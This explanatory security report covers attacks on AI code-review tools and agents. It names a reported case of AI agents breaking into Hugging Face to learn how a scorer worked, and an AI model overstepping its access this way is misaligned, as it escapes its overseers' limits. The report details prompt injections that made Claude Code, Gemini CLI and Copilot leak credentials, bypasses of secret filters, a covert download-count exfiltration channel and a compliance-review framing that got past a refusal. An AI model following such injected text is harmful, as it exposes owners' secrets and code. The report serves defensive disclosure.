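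A code review tool's stored verdicts include a list of weaknesses and where to find them, and each entry is useful to an attacker until someone fixes the fault. Hackers stole a list of this kind from F5, a maker of network equipment, along with some of its source code. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the theft gave them "a technical advantage" and ordered federal agencies to install F5's updates within days, according to The Hacker News (2025). TechRadar's *'Significant' threat to US networks after hackers stole F5 source code* reports that F5 said the files described no critical or remotely exploitable faults and that it knew of no attacks using the faults they did describe. A review tool's list would contain false alarms, which a thief would have to weed out, but it could cover many companies' code.

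The largest known exposure of prompts and answers at a company's internal AI service involved Lilli, which the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. Lilli stored the same kinds of data as a review tool, though it is not one. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, by the security company CodeWall, describes how CodeWall's AI agent got into the database in February 2026, within two hours and without a password. The agent used SQL injection, so it did not have to trick a language model. It found 46.5 million chat messages in readable form, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts.

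An attacker who steals a review tool's credentials can use them to reach other systems. A code reviewer needs a key to fetch code and post comments, and some have wider permissions. CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, can also change its customers' code. A stolen key works until someone cancels it, even if the operator has already fixed the flaw that let the thief in.

### What stolen rules are worth

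An attacker who steals the checker's prompt, criteria and thresholds can build a close copy of it. If the tool uses a model that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, the attacker can run the copy on their own computer. If the model is available only as a paid service, the attacker can pay for access and supply the stolen prompt.

The copy makes evasion easier because the attacker can see scores that the real tool doesn't show, and can stop revising once a draft falls just below the blocking threshold. A long search like Kaneko's can run on the copy without the operator noticing. The results should also carry over to the real tool better than those from an ordinary surrogate, because the copy uses the same model and prompt.

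An attacker who obtains a tool's stored submissions and their verdicts can also use them to train a surrogate model, much like the scores that Pearce and Landers collected from Proofpoint's e-mail headers.

AI agents have also broken into outside systems for this kind of information. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents seemed to have attacked the AI platform Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked.

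### Reading data, changing verdicts and using permissions

An attacker who breaks into a review tool may read data, silently change verdicts, or use the tool's permissions to act in other systems. One flaw may allow only one of these, so an operator has to establish which were possible.

The HotCRP flaw let the thief read submissions but, according to Kohler, not alter them or see their authors and reviews. This limits the damage, but the operator can't undo it the way a company can replace a stolen key in minutes, because anyone who has read an unpublished paper still knows what it says.

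At McKinsey, the intruder could also have changed how the system behaved. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as the chats, and CodeWall says its agent could have rewritten them with a single command. In a review tool, an edit like this could make the checker ignore one type of fault while its verdicts still looked normal. A database can record every change if the operator turns recording on, though someone still has to check the records, so CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no log trail is too strong as a general rule.

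CodeWall sells automated attack testing, so its account is partly an advertisement. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of hearing about them and said an outside investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. The same article cites the analyst Edward Kiledjian, who thinks CodeWall probably found a serious flaw but blurred the difference between being able to reach data and taking it. The case is good evidence that one old-fashioned flaw can expose both chats and rules, but weaker evidence of how much CodeWall copied.

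Read access can also lead to changed verdicts without any further hacking. At ICLR, anyone with the stolen names knew whom to bribe. The organisers learned that someone might have been exploiting the flaw since 11 November, more than two weeks before they heard of it. They could therefore no longer trust any score that had changed during the discussion between authors and reviewers. They restored every review to its state before that discussion, which also erased honest changes of mind, and gave each paper a new area chair.

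If the attacker uses the tool's permissions, the damage spreads to systems that the operator doesn't run. Someone with a code review tool's key might add malicious code to a customer's project, and the customer's records would attribute the change to a trusted tool. Cancelling the key stops further changes, but each customer still has to find and undo the earlier ones.

Some flaws make all three kinds of harm possible. On the day of the HotCRP theft, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL reported a separate HotCRP flaw in code that was 21 months old. It could allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on the server. Such programs can usually read and change whatever the server can, and use any keys it holds.

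### One service, many customers

Many review tools run on their supplier's computers, and customers reach them over the internet. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (2025), Patrick Opet, the security chief of the bank JPMorganChase, warns that this model has become the default for business software and is often the only one on offer. Infosecurity Magazine's *JPMorgan CISO Urges SaaS Security Reset* summarises one of his concerns as "concentration risk", meaning that a breach at one supplier can harm a whole system of customers. Opet also argues that these services have worn away the boundary between a company's trusted internal systems and everything outside. A hosted code reviewer is a clear example, since it needs a standing connection to private repositories.

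When many companies share one review service, break-ins can become rarer but much larger. Suppose 1,000 companies each run their own review tool, and each tool has a 1% chance of a break-in per year. On average, 10 companies suffer a break-in each year. Now suppose all 1,000 use one service, which also has a 1% chance per year. If a break-in there reaches every company, the average is still 10 companies a year, but all 1,000 are affected at once, about once in 100 years.

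The chance is unlikely to stay the same, though. A thousand customers' data justifies far more effort from an attacker than one customer's, but a large service can afford better security than most of its customers. On these assumptions, the shared service lowers the average number of victims if it keeps its risk below 1%, but it can't remove the possibility of one very large breach.

A shared service also makes repairs faster. OpenReview fixed its flaw about an hour after ICLR reported it, which protected every conference on the site. HotCRP's hosted site also got its fix quickly, but organisations running their own copies of the open-source software had to install the update themselves. Separate copies spread the data out but share the same software flaws.

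### Urban VPN

Urban VPN, the browser extension that Koi caught sending users' AI conversations to its publisher, shows how much a checker with many users can collect. It is mainly a free VPN, which hides a user's internet address. Its store page also advertised "AI protection", which was supposed to check prompts for personal data and chatbot answers for unsafe links, and warn the user.

A checker like this needs to read each prompt before the user sends it and each answer when it arrives. It can look for things like phone numbers on the user's own computer, without sending the text anywhere. But an extension that can read the page and contact a server could just as easily send a copy of the text to that server.

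Koi found that the copying began with version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025. Jacobs reports in *These popular browser extensions protecting your AI chats were actually copying them* that the extension contained scripts for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI. When a user opened one of these services, a script routed the page's traffic through the extension's own code. The extension then sent the prompts, answers, times and conversation identifiers to Urban VPN's servers, even after the user had turned off the VPN or the AI warnings.

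Browsers update extensions automatically, so people who had installed a VPN extension months earlier received the new code. According to Koi, they never saw the updated consent notice.

Koi found the same code in three related extensions, and all four were available for Chrome and Edge. The user numbers in The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats* add up to 8.03 million, although anyone with two of the extensions counts twice. Seven of the eight store listings had a "Featured" badge, which Google says it awards only after its staff have reviewed the extension.

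Urban VPN's publisher, Urban Cyber Security, did not respond when Infosecurity Magazine asked about the findings in December 2025 for *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations*. It also did not reply in spring 2026 when Tom's Guide, for *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol*, asked why it collected and sold user data.

The closest thing the company has to a defence is its privacy policy of June 2025. As quoted in The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025), the policy says that the company collects prompts and answers for safe browsing and marketing analytics, and that it tries to remove personal details but can't guarantee to remove them all. It also says that the company shares raw browsing data with BIScience, an affiliated firm that sells insights from it. The consent notice mentioned AI chats, but gave protection as the reason for processing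 them. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) describes the collection as technically disclosed but far outside what users expect. That seems fair, though too lenient on the company where earlier users are concerned.

In January 2025 an anonymous researcher accused BIScience and its partners of building features into extensions to give themselves an accepted reason to read browsing history. The "AI protection" feature may also have been meant to justify the access, but this is only a suspicion.

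All eight listings were gone by 23 December 2025, but Koi did not know whether Google or the publisher had removed the Chrome versions. 24 Канал's *Ці розширення для браузера насправді полюють за вашими приватними даними* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on work by the security company G Data, describes the same behaviour in a later version, 5.10.3. Since August 2026, Google has required extensions to collect only the data they need and to tell users when their data practices change after installation, according to Android Authority's *Google is finally banning Chrome extensions that let you jailbreak chatbots* (2026).

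A proposed class action in California accuses the company and its parent of wiretapping, Kim (2026) reported on 3 December in *VPN Tool 'Featured' By Google Sold AI Chats, User Says*. In November, when lawyers were still collecting claims, TechRadar's *Urban VPN under legal scrutiny* (2026) noted that no court had ruled on the allegations.

Urban VPN's operator collected the chats itself, without anyone breaking in. But a hijacker who could publish an update in the company's name would have gained the same access to the same browsers, and attackers have taken over other add-ons this way. The data is clearly in demand. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) describes add-ons that posed as productivity tools and secretly collected chats with ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

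### On the device, in passing, or in storage

How much an intruder can take depends on where the tool runs and what it keeps.

| Design | Past content an intruder can read | New content an intruder can read | Access to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on the user's device | Whatever that device has saved | That device's, or everyone's if the intruder controls updates | Anyone with a copy can study them |
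| Runs on a server and keeps no content | None | All customers', until the operator removes the intruder | Intruders only |
| Runs on a server and stores everything | All customers' | All customers', until the operator removes the intruder | Intruders only |

The entries assume that the intruder gets full control of the device or server, and that a tool on the device sends nothing out. Urban VPN's code ran on users' own computers but sent their chats to a central server, so a customer needs to ask what leaves the device as well as where the checking happens.

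A short break-in yields much less if the tool keeps no content. Lilli handled about 500,000 prompts a month. If it had stored no content, an intruder who stayed for a week would have seen roughly 120,000 prompts and as many answers, together about 0.5% of the 46.5 million messages in its database. However, the tool would still need its rules and credentials, so an intruder could still change verdicts or enter customers' systems. Customers also have to take the operator's word that it deletes everything.

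An operator can use stored records to spot repeated probing and to find out which verdicts an intruder changed. ICLR could restore its reviews only because earlier versions still existed. To identify and reverse such changes, the operator needs the old verdicts and their dates, but can often delete the papers, code or chats much sooner.

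## Break-ins through material submitted for review

A review tool has to open material from strangers, often on a machine that also holds credentials. If the material can make that machine run a command, the stranger who submitted it can read and use the credentials.

The problem is clearest in code review. Many AI code reviewers run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a program automatically when someone opens a pull request or posts an issue (a bug report or request). The program runs on a temporary computer called a runner and needs a key for the AI provider and a token for the repository. It usually gets both as environment variables, which are named values that a computer passes to the programs it starts. Microsoft (2026) points out that a runner may also hold cloud credentials and keys for publishing software.

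An instruction hidden in a pull request can make a model with tool access read environment variables and post them publicly, whereas one hidden in a research paper only changes a score. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the model, because review tools also run conventional programs on submitted code, and some of those programs execute part of it.

A developer's own computer is vulnerable in the same way. Research by the AI Now Institute shows that when someone asks an agent from Anthropic or OpenAI to check third-party code for security problems, malicious code can run on the machine where the agent works.

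### CodeRabbit

In January 2025 Nils Amiet, a researcher at the security company Kudelski Security, got into the production servers of CodeRabbit, a commercial AI code reviewer. CodeRabbit advertised a million repositories under review. To break in, Amiet used a free trial account, a private repository created for the purpose and one pull request (Amiet, 2025, *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*).

CodeRabbit runs a language model and dozens of conventional analysis programs on the changed files. One of these programs, Rubocop, checks Ruby code. It reads its settings from a file in the repository, which can specify an extension to load, also written in Ruby. Whoever opened a pull request supplied both the settings and the extension, and could therefore run any program on CodeRabbit's server.

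This would have mattered much less if Rubocop had run in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. CodeRabbit routinely used a sandbox but had deployed Rubocop outside it.

Rubocop also inherited the server's environment variables, although it needs no credentials to check Ruby files. Amiet's program sent these variables to a computer the researchers controlled. The variables included keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, the password to CodeRabbit's database, and the private key of its GitHub app.

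The private key was the most valuable item. A GitHub app uses such a key to prove its identity, and can then request an access token for any customer who has installed it. Each token soon expires, but anyone with the key can request another. Customers had given CodeRabbit permission to write to their code, so a thief could have copied private repositories, altered a project's history or replaced its downloads with malware. The app could not change the workflow files that GitHub Actions runs, so a thief could not have used the most direct way to get the customers' own secrets.

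This key probably gave access to fewer than a million repositories. That figure is CodeRabbit's total and seems to include repositories on GitLab and other platforms, which a GitHub key doesn't open. The server also held a GitLab token, however. The GitHub app had more than 80,000 installations, each covering at least one repository. Amiet tried the key on only a couple of them, to avoid disrupting the service. CodeRabbit reviewed its own code with its product, so the key also opened the company's private repositories.

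While Amiet's program was running on CodeRabbit's server, CodeRabbit's AI reviewer read the same pull request and posted a comment correctly warning of a critical security risk. The comment did not stop the program, and a more accurate reviewer would not have prevented the break-in.

According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company switched Rubocop off within an hour of the report, replaced the relevant credentials within three hours and moved Rubocop into the sandbox within twelve. It then checked its other services, found none outside the sandbox, and added automatic checks to stop anyone from deploying one outside it again. The chief executive took full responsibility for the oversight.

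CodeRabbit says its investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. In the summary at the top of its statement, the company goes further, saying that no customer data was accessed. The first wording is safer, because a thief using the app's key would have looked much like the app itself.

Both sides published their accounts on 19 August 2025, nearly seven months after the fix. Amiet praises CodeRabbit's response and adds that other vendors never answered the researchers' reports, leaving their products vulnerable.

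### Qodo

Amiet had already found flaws in another AI code reviewer, the open-source Qodo Merge, and returned to it after CodeRabbit. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes the exchange of fixes and bypasses that followed, which lasted more than a year.

Qodo Merge let people change its settings in a pull request comment. One setting was the address the tool used to contact GitHub. An attacker could change the address, and the tool would send its GitHub token to the new one. Amiet published this in August 2024, when it was still exploitable.

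Qodo responded with a list of 16 forbidden settings. But Dynaconf, the library that handled the settings, could evaluate some values as instructions, and Amiet used this feature to change the same setting without writing its name. Qodo then added another entry to the list but still did not change the feature, and Amiet bypassed the list again.

The early version also had a flaw that depended on prompt injection. GitLab, a rival of GitHub, treats certain lines in a comment as commands. An attacker could trick the model into writing the line that approves a change, even if the model had not judged the code to be good. GitLab would then carry out the command with the tool's permissions, which might be greater than the attacker's.

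In 2025 Amiet turned to the hosted version, Qodo Merge Pro, which had over 15,000 installations with read and write access to customers' code. A settings file in a repository could make Dynaconf copy the server's environment variables into a setting with a harmless name. Amiet then ran the tool's command for displaying its settings, which left out those whose names suggested a secret but showed this one. The variables included a key to Qodo's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account with full administrator permissions.

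Amiet reported this in April 2025, and Qodo pushed a fix the next day. This time the company dealt with the cause by switching off Dynaconf's evaluation of settings.

A few months later Amiet noticed that a settings file could also load a Python program from the server's disk. Another feature of the tool copied documentation to that disk from a repository the user chose. Amiet combined the two and ran a program on Qodo's production server at the second attempt. The environment variables contained the same AWS key, which Qodo had not replaced in the roughly five months since Amiet first reported it.

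Qodo replied that the AWS key belonged to a development environment with no customer data. Amiet sent back a list of servers and stored secrets visible with the key, several with "prod" (for "production") in their names. Qodo said these were misnamed. An outsider can't settle this, but it affects only how much harm someone could have done with the key. A program on the production server could have reached customers' repositories without the key.

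Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* confirms that the flaw allowed remote code execution and that the researcher reached sensitive credentials. At that stage of its investigation, the company had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw in the wild and no evidence that customer data had been exposed. It hired an outside security firm to check its repairs. Qodo had fixed all the reported flaws by October 2025.

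CodeRabbit and Qodo made the same basic mistake: they let a submission supply settings as well as content, and a program applied those settings in a place where it could read powerful keys. CodeRabbit's weakness was one helper program running in the wrong place, whereas Qodo's was in the configuration of the main application, where it was harder to isolate. CodeRabbit replaced its exposed keys the same day, but Qodo kept using one that an outsider had read.

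### Comment and Control

Of these attacks, only the GitLab trick involved deceiving a language model. On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published another attack of that kind, which made AI agents from three vendors reveal credentials. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped extend it beyond the first vendor. Guan called it "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct malware. The attacker's instructions and the stolen credentials both travel through GitHub.

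One target was Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for checking pull requests for security flaws. The tool inserted the pull request's title directly into the model's prompt. Guan wrote a title containing instructions to run commands and report the output. The model followed them, and the tool posted an Anthropic key and a GitHub token on the pull request as a "security finding". According to Guan's account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), this happened because the developers chose not to limit which commands the model could run and chose to pass on all of the tool's environment variables.

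The other two agents are general coding assistants. Google's Gemini CLI Action answers issues on a repository. When Guan's team added a fake "trusted content" section to an issue, the agent published its own key in a public comment. GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code to resolve issues. Guan hid the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so a developer who assigned the issue to Copilot would see only an innocent request.

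Copilot had three further protections, and none of them held:

- A filter removed secrets from the environment of any command that Copilot ran. The programs that had started the command still held the secrets, and the command could read them there.
- A scanner looked for keys in anything Copilot was about to publish. It searched for their usual form, so it missed keys that Copilot had encoded.
- A firewall blocked connections to unknown sites, but it had to allow GitHub, where Copilot then published the keys in a pull request.

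GitHub's default settings give some protection against strangers. Outside contributors usually work in a fork, their own copy of the repository, and GitHub Actions normally withholds secrets from pull requests from forks. However, OODA Loop reports that most AI agent integrations need a different trigger that supplies the secrets. Attackers can also break in through comments.

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them, but their fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. It paid Guan $100, blocked the command that had listed the environment variables, and added a warning to the documentation. Guan replied that a different command would reveal the same variables. Google paid $1,337 and added more safety instructions to Gemini's prompt. GitHub at first closed the report as a known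 issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had designed Copilot to prevent this kind of attack. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the problem an architectural limitation.

According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan thinks the fixes by Google and Anthropic do not remove the cause, because the agents kept tools they do not need. Guan did not try a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so this view was a prediction when it was published.

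Anthropic also told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is defensible if owners use the tool only on code from people they trust, but a security reviewer is most useful on code from untrusted contributors.

A separate dispute arose over the companies' silence. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, did not publish advisories or request entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic had known about its flaw since October 2025. Without a catalogue entry, the scanners that companies use to find outdated software do not flag the affected versions, and people with an old version may never learn that they are exposed.

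One possible explanation is that such an entry normally tells users which version removes the flaw, and no version removes prompt injection. This seems a poor reason to stay silent, since users need to know about a problem even more when they can't fix it by updating. The Next Web also argues that a thief can do the same damage with a token regardless of how they got it.

Guan describes the work as the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across three major agents. The company Aikido Security had already publicly warned of the pattern in Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub's AI Inference in December 2025, and had found at least five Fortune 500 companies exposed, according to The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks*.

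### Flaws in the software around the model

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Meged attacked them in the vendors' own repositories, with the vendors' default settings. Developers also use these agents to review pull requests and sort issues, although they are not dedicated review tools.

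Meged places the flaws in the harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions and controls which actions to allow. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism". For example, the harness may approve a command because the command only reads data, and a later step may publish the output by default. Each decision looks reasonable, but together they can publish a password.

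A malicious issue could lead Claude Code to run the attacker's code and reveal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic. Anthropic patched this several times, but after each patch Meged found another way to do it. Meged says the patches showed where to look next.

The last method leaked secrets through Hugging Face's public download counts, so the agent didn't have to connect to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code could fetch pages from Hugging Face without asking permission, and anyone can publish files there. Hugging Face counts each fetch as a download, so an attacker could have the agent encode a secret in its choice of files to fetch, then read the secret from the counts. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes this channel, which Anthropic closed in Claude Code version 2.1.163.

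**Gemini CLI.** Google's April 2026 advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two faults. When the agent ran unattended, it trusted settings in the folder it was working on, even if a stranger had submitted that folder for review. CodeRabbit and Qodo made similar mistakes. The agent also ignored the owner's list of permitted commands when running in a mode that skips approval, so an owner who had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed every command. Google fixed both faults in version 0.39.1, but the fix broke some customers' workflows. The advisory credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security.

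Some workflows run Codex in several stages that share a folder. An attacker who influenced an early stage could write instructions into AGENTS.md, which later stages read as trusted guidance. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and now documents the file as untrusted input. Other organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed.

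Two reports from June 2026 describe related flaws in Anthropic's software for running Claude Code on GitHub. Microsoft found that Anthropic had put the agent's command tool in a sandbox with the secrets removed, but had left the file-reading tool outside, where it could open a system file containing them. As at CodeRabbit, the sandbox worked but did not cover everything. Anthropic blocked access to the file on 5 May, six days after Microsoft reported the flaw.

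Microsoft's researchers found nothing in an hour of automated testing with an AI model that could not see the software's code. They found the flaw after giving the model the code. They also had to get past Claude's tendency not to print a key, which they did by presenting the task as a compliance review.

The other report, *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026), is about who can give the agent work. By default, the agent was supposed to accept requests only from people with write access to the repository. But it accepted requests from any GitHub app without checking the app's permissions, and anyone can create an app. Anthropic fixed this four days after learning of it in January. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, also found that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start the agent, and that many projects had copied that workflow.

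The vendors and databases scored four of these findings:

| Finding | CVSS score | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Meged and Lisichkin) | 10.0 | Enforce the command list, stop trusting folders automatically |
| Claude Code Security Review (Guan) | 9.4 | Block one command |
| Claude Code on GitHub (RyotaK) | 7.8 | Bar apps by default, hide the public summary, remove secrets from commands |
| Claude Code, Hugging Face channel (Meged) | 6.0 | Close the channel |

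The scores are only roughly comparable, because they come from different organisations, use at least two versions of the scale and measure different things. The 10.0 is for an attack that needs no account privileges or help from the victim and lets the attacker read, change and disable everything. The 6.0 in OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) covers only the theft of data through one channel, which requires certain conditions and some part played by a user. It doesn't cover the earlier flaws that let an attacker run code, so it understates what Meged achieved against Claude Code overall.

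Meged says Anthropic paid for every finding and ran dozens of checks, and doesn't accuse it of carelessness. But Meged objects to paying for each bypass separately, because this suggests that every patch closes the matter when the same weakness is still there. Meged prefers Google's approach. Google told customers that the design was at fault by announcing a change to its "trust model". It also published an advisory, which customers did not get for Comment and Control.

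### Ordinary flaws and prompt injection

The attacks on CodeRabbit and Qodo's servers used ordinary software flaws. Attackers can exploit these flaws reliably, because a program that applies a settings file does so every time, regardless of the AI model's output. But developers can also remove them completely. For example, if Rubocop runs in a sandbox that contains no secrets, a malicious extension can't steal any.

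Prompt injection is less predictable. A model may refuse, as Claude tended to when asked for a key, and a new version may respond differently. It is also harder to fix, because the agent has to read the text that carries the attack.

Ordinary bugs and prompt injection often occur together. Gemini CLI failed to enforce its command list, which was an ordinary bug, and prompt injection was the way to exploit it. Google could fix the bug without making the model any harder to deceive. Narrow fixes failed against both kinds of attack, including Qodo's list of forbidden settings and Anthropic's early patches to Claude Code.

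The size of the possible loss depended on what the intruder could reach after getting in:

| Target | Way in | Credentials exposed | What they opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Ordinary flaw | Private key of the GitHub app | Code of every customer on GitHub |
| Qodo Merge Pro | Ordinary flaw | AWS administrator key | Everything in that AWS account |
| Claude Code Security Review | Prompt injection | Anthropic key, GitHub token | Paid AI use, and one repository within the token's limits |
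| Gemini CLI Action | Prompt injection | Gemini key | Paid AI use |
| Claude Code on GitHub (RyotaK) | Faulty permission check, then prompt injection | Credentials for obtaining an app token | Write access to one repository, or to the action that many others run |

The ordinary flaws led to larger losses here because CodeRabbit and Qodo each served thousands of customers from shared servers. A prompt injection that read the environment variables on CodeRabbit's server would have exposed the same private key. If that server had held only a token for the repository under review, Amiet's program would have gained access to a repository that Amiet already owned.

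Limiting the token to a single repository would not be enough for a tool like Claude Code Security Review, which reviews code that a stranger submits to someone else's repository. Even that token would give the stranger access they didn't already have, so its permissions also have to be narrow. A security review tool needs to read the change and post a comment, and it can do both without running any command requested in a pull request.

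An attacker can also use a small permission to gain a larger one. In the workflow that RyotaK examined, a stranger could steal a token that allowed little more than editing issues. The thief could then wait for a trusted developer to ask Claude for help in an issue, and change the request before Claude read it. Claude would treat the altered text as the developer's own and could hand over credentials with full write access. Anthropic has since made the agent ignore text edited after the request. To judge how much harm a stolen token could do, an operator therefore has to consider how other programs will act on anything the thief can write.

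### Demonstrations and real attacks

The break-ins at CodeRabbit and Qodo, Comment and Control, and the findings by Novee, Microsoft and RyotaK were all the work of researchers, who reported them to the companies and, by their own accounts, stopped once they had shown what was possible. The attacks worked on real products, and at CodeRabbit and Qodo on live servers, but these cases are not evidence that criminals used them.

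The companies' statements support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. CodeRabbit and Qodo found no sign of malicious use, and the entry for the Hugging Face channel listed no known exploitation in June 2026. But a careful thief might leave few signs. Guan notes that stolen keys can appear in a log that owners rarely read.

The Next Web says flaws of this kind are already under attack, but it names no victim of Comment and Control. Microsoft has better evidence of real attempts. It began its research after seeing prompt injections in public repositories that used AI agents from several vendors. In one case, someone posted a false feature request on a copy of a large open-source documentation project. The project's AI agent followed the instructions in the request and added a hidden script to a page. If a maintainer had merged the change and published the page, the script would have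 stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test which instructions worked, but does not know whether they meant to report the flaw or exploit it.

At least one attack went beyond testing. RyotaK reports that on 17 February 2026 someone exploited a similar misconfiguration in the GitHub workflows of Cline, an AI coding assistant. The attack came a month after RyotaK had warned Anthropic about its example workflow and more than three months before the warning became public.

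## Break-ins through suppliers, stolen keys and poisoned models

An attacker can also take over a review tool without submitting anything to it. Most review tools consist largely of other people's software, which build systems often download and update automatically. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a component or service the target relies on. The attacker might hijack an account that publishes a component's updates, find a key that its developers forgot to cancel, or tamper with the model that gives the verdicts.

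### LiteLLM's forgotten key

In October 2026, a forgotten key led to a malicious version of LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and AI models. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains that developers use it to send requests to many companies' models through a single interface. A review tool that uses LiteLLM sends it the content to review and the criteria to apply. LiteLLM adds the key for the right provider, forwards the request and returns the verdict. It supports Jev, the checker that returns only probabilities, among other models.

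Whoever controls the gateway can read every submission and its criteria, take the provider keys, and change the model's verdict. The gateway's logs can also expose keys. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug involving guardrails, the checks that customers add to screen requests. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request, the log could include API keys in plain text, and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

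*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's final account of the October attack. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a settings file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and open pull requests. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

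On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token. The agents needed a token to open pull requests, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and nobody had narrowed its permissions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. GitHub asks owners to confirm their identity again before some sensitive changes, but not when they use this kind of token.

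That evening the attacker added workflows to temporary branches of two internal repositories, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The workflows sent the build system's secrets to an outside address, which gave the attacker the GitHub tokens of two more engineers. The attacker deleted the records of both runs within minutes.

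The attacker then tried to make LiteLLM's release system take its code from a lookalike repository, whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so on 21 October they used the owner's token to switch off this protection and made the change.

Normally, an engineer had to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, had to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers publish, because it wanted to release fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, and think the attacker used separate identities to avoid attention. If so, relaxing the rule only made the attack less noticeable.

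The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at 11:39 UTC on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software, followed at 11:46. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, but LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

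The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that had nothing to do with LiteLLM. It searched for cloud credentials, saved browser logins and the sign-in files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). It also tried to extract stored credentials and model settings from the gateway's database.

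The number of victims is unknown. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), but a single company's build system can download the same package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could run, so some of the theft clearly succeeded. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

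LiteLLM at first suspected a recently patched flaw and thought the attacker had found the GitHub tokens in the gateway's logs. Its later investigation led to a different explanation, but the company had also noticed that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response. A gateway that logs responses therefore stores the token too.

### Trivy, and LiteLLM's earlier break-in

LiteLLM had already distributed malware once that year, in March, after attackers hijacked Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM used to check software for known flaws. Trivy doesn't need a language model, but developers run it in the same build systems as AI code reviewers, close to the same secrets.

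Attackers stole a privileged access token for Aqua Security's Trivy scanner in late February, according to a timeline by the blogger Stéphane Robert. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced credentials, but later acknowledged "incomplete early containment" (Aqua Security, 2026). On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

They also changed Trivy's GitHub action, which runs the scanner in GitHub workflows. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes how the group, known as TeamPCP, used one of Aqua's automated accounts to redirect 75 of the action's 76 tags. A tag is a label, usually a version number, for a particular copy of the code, and anyone who controls the repository can move it to another copy. Users who had deliberately stayed on an old version could therefore receive the new malware.

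The malware copied secrets from the memory of the program that runs build jobs, according to OODA Loop's *Aqua's Trivy Vulnerability Scanner Hit by Supply Chain Attack*. That memory can hold secrets that the workflow never gave to the scanner. Aqua removed the malicious files after about three hours, but the attackers planted more Docker images on 22 March. Docker warned in *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) that anyone who had downloaded affected images might have had cloud credentials, server login keys and build-system secrets stolen.

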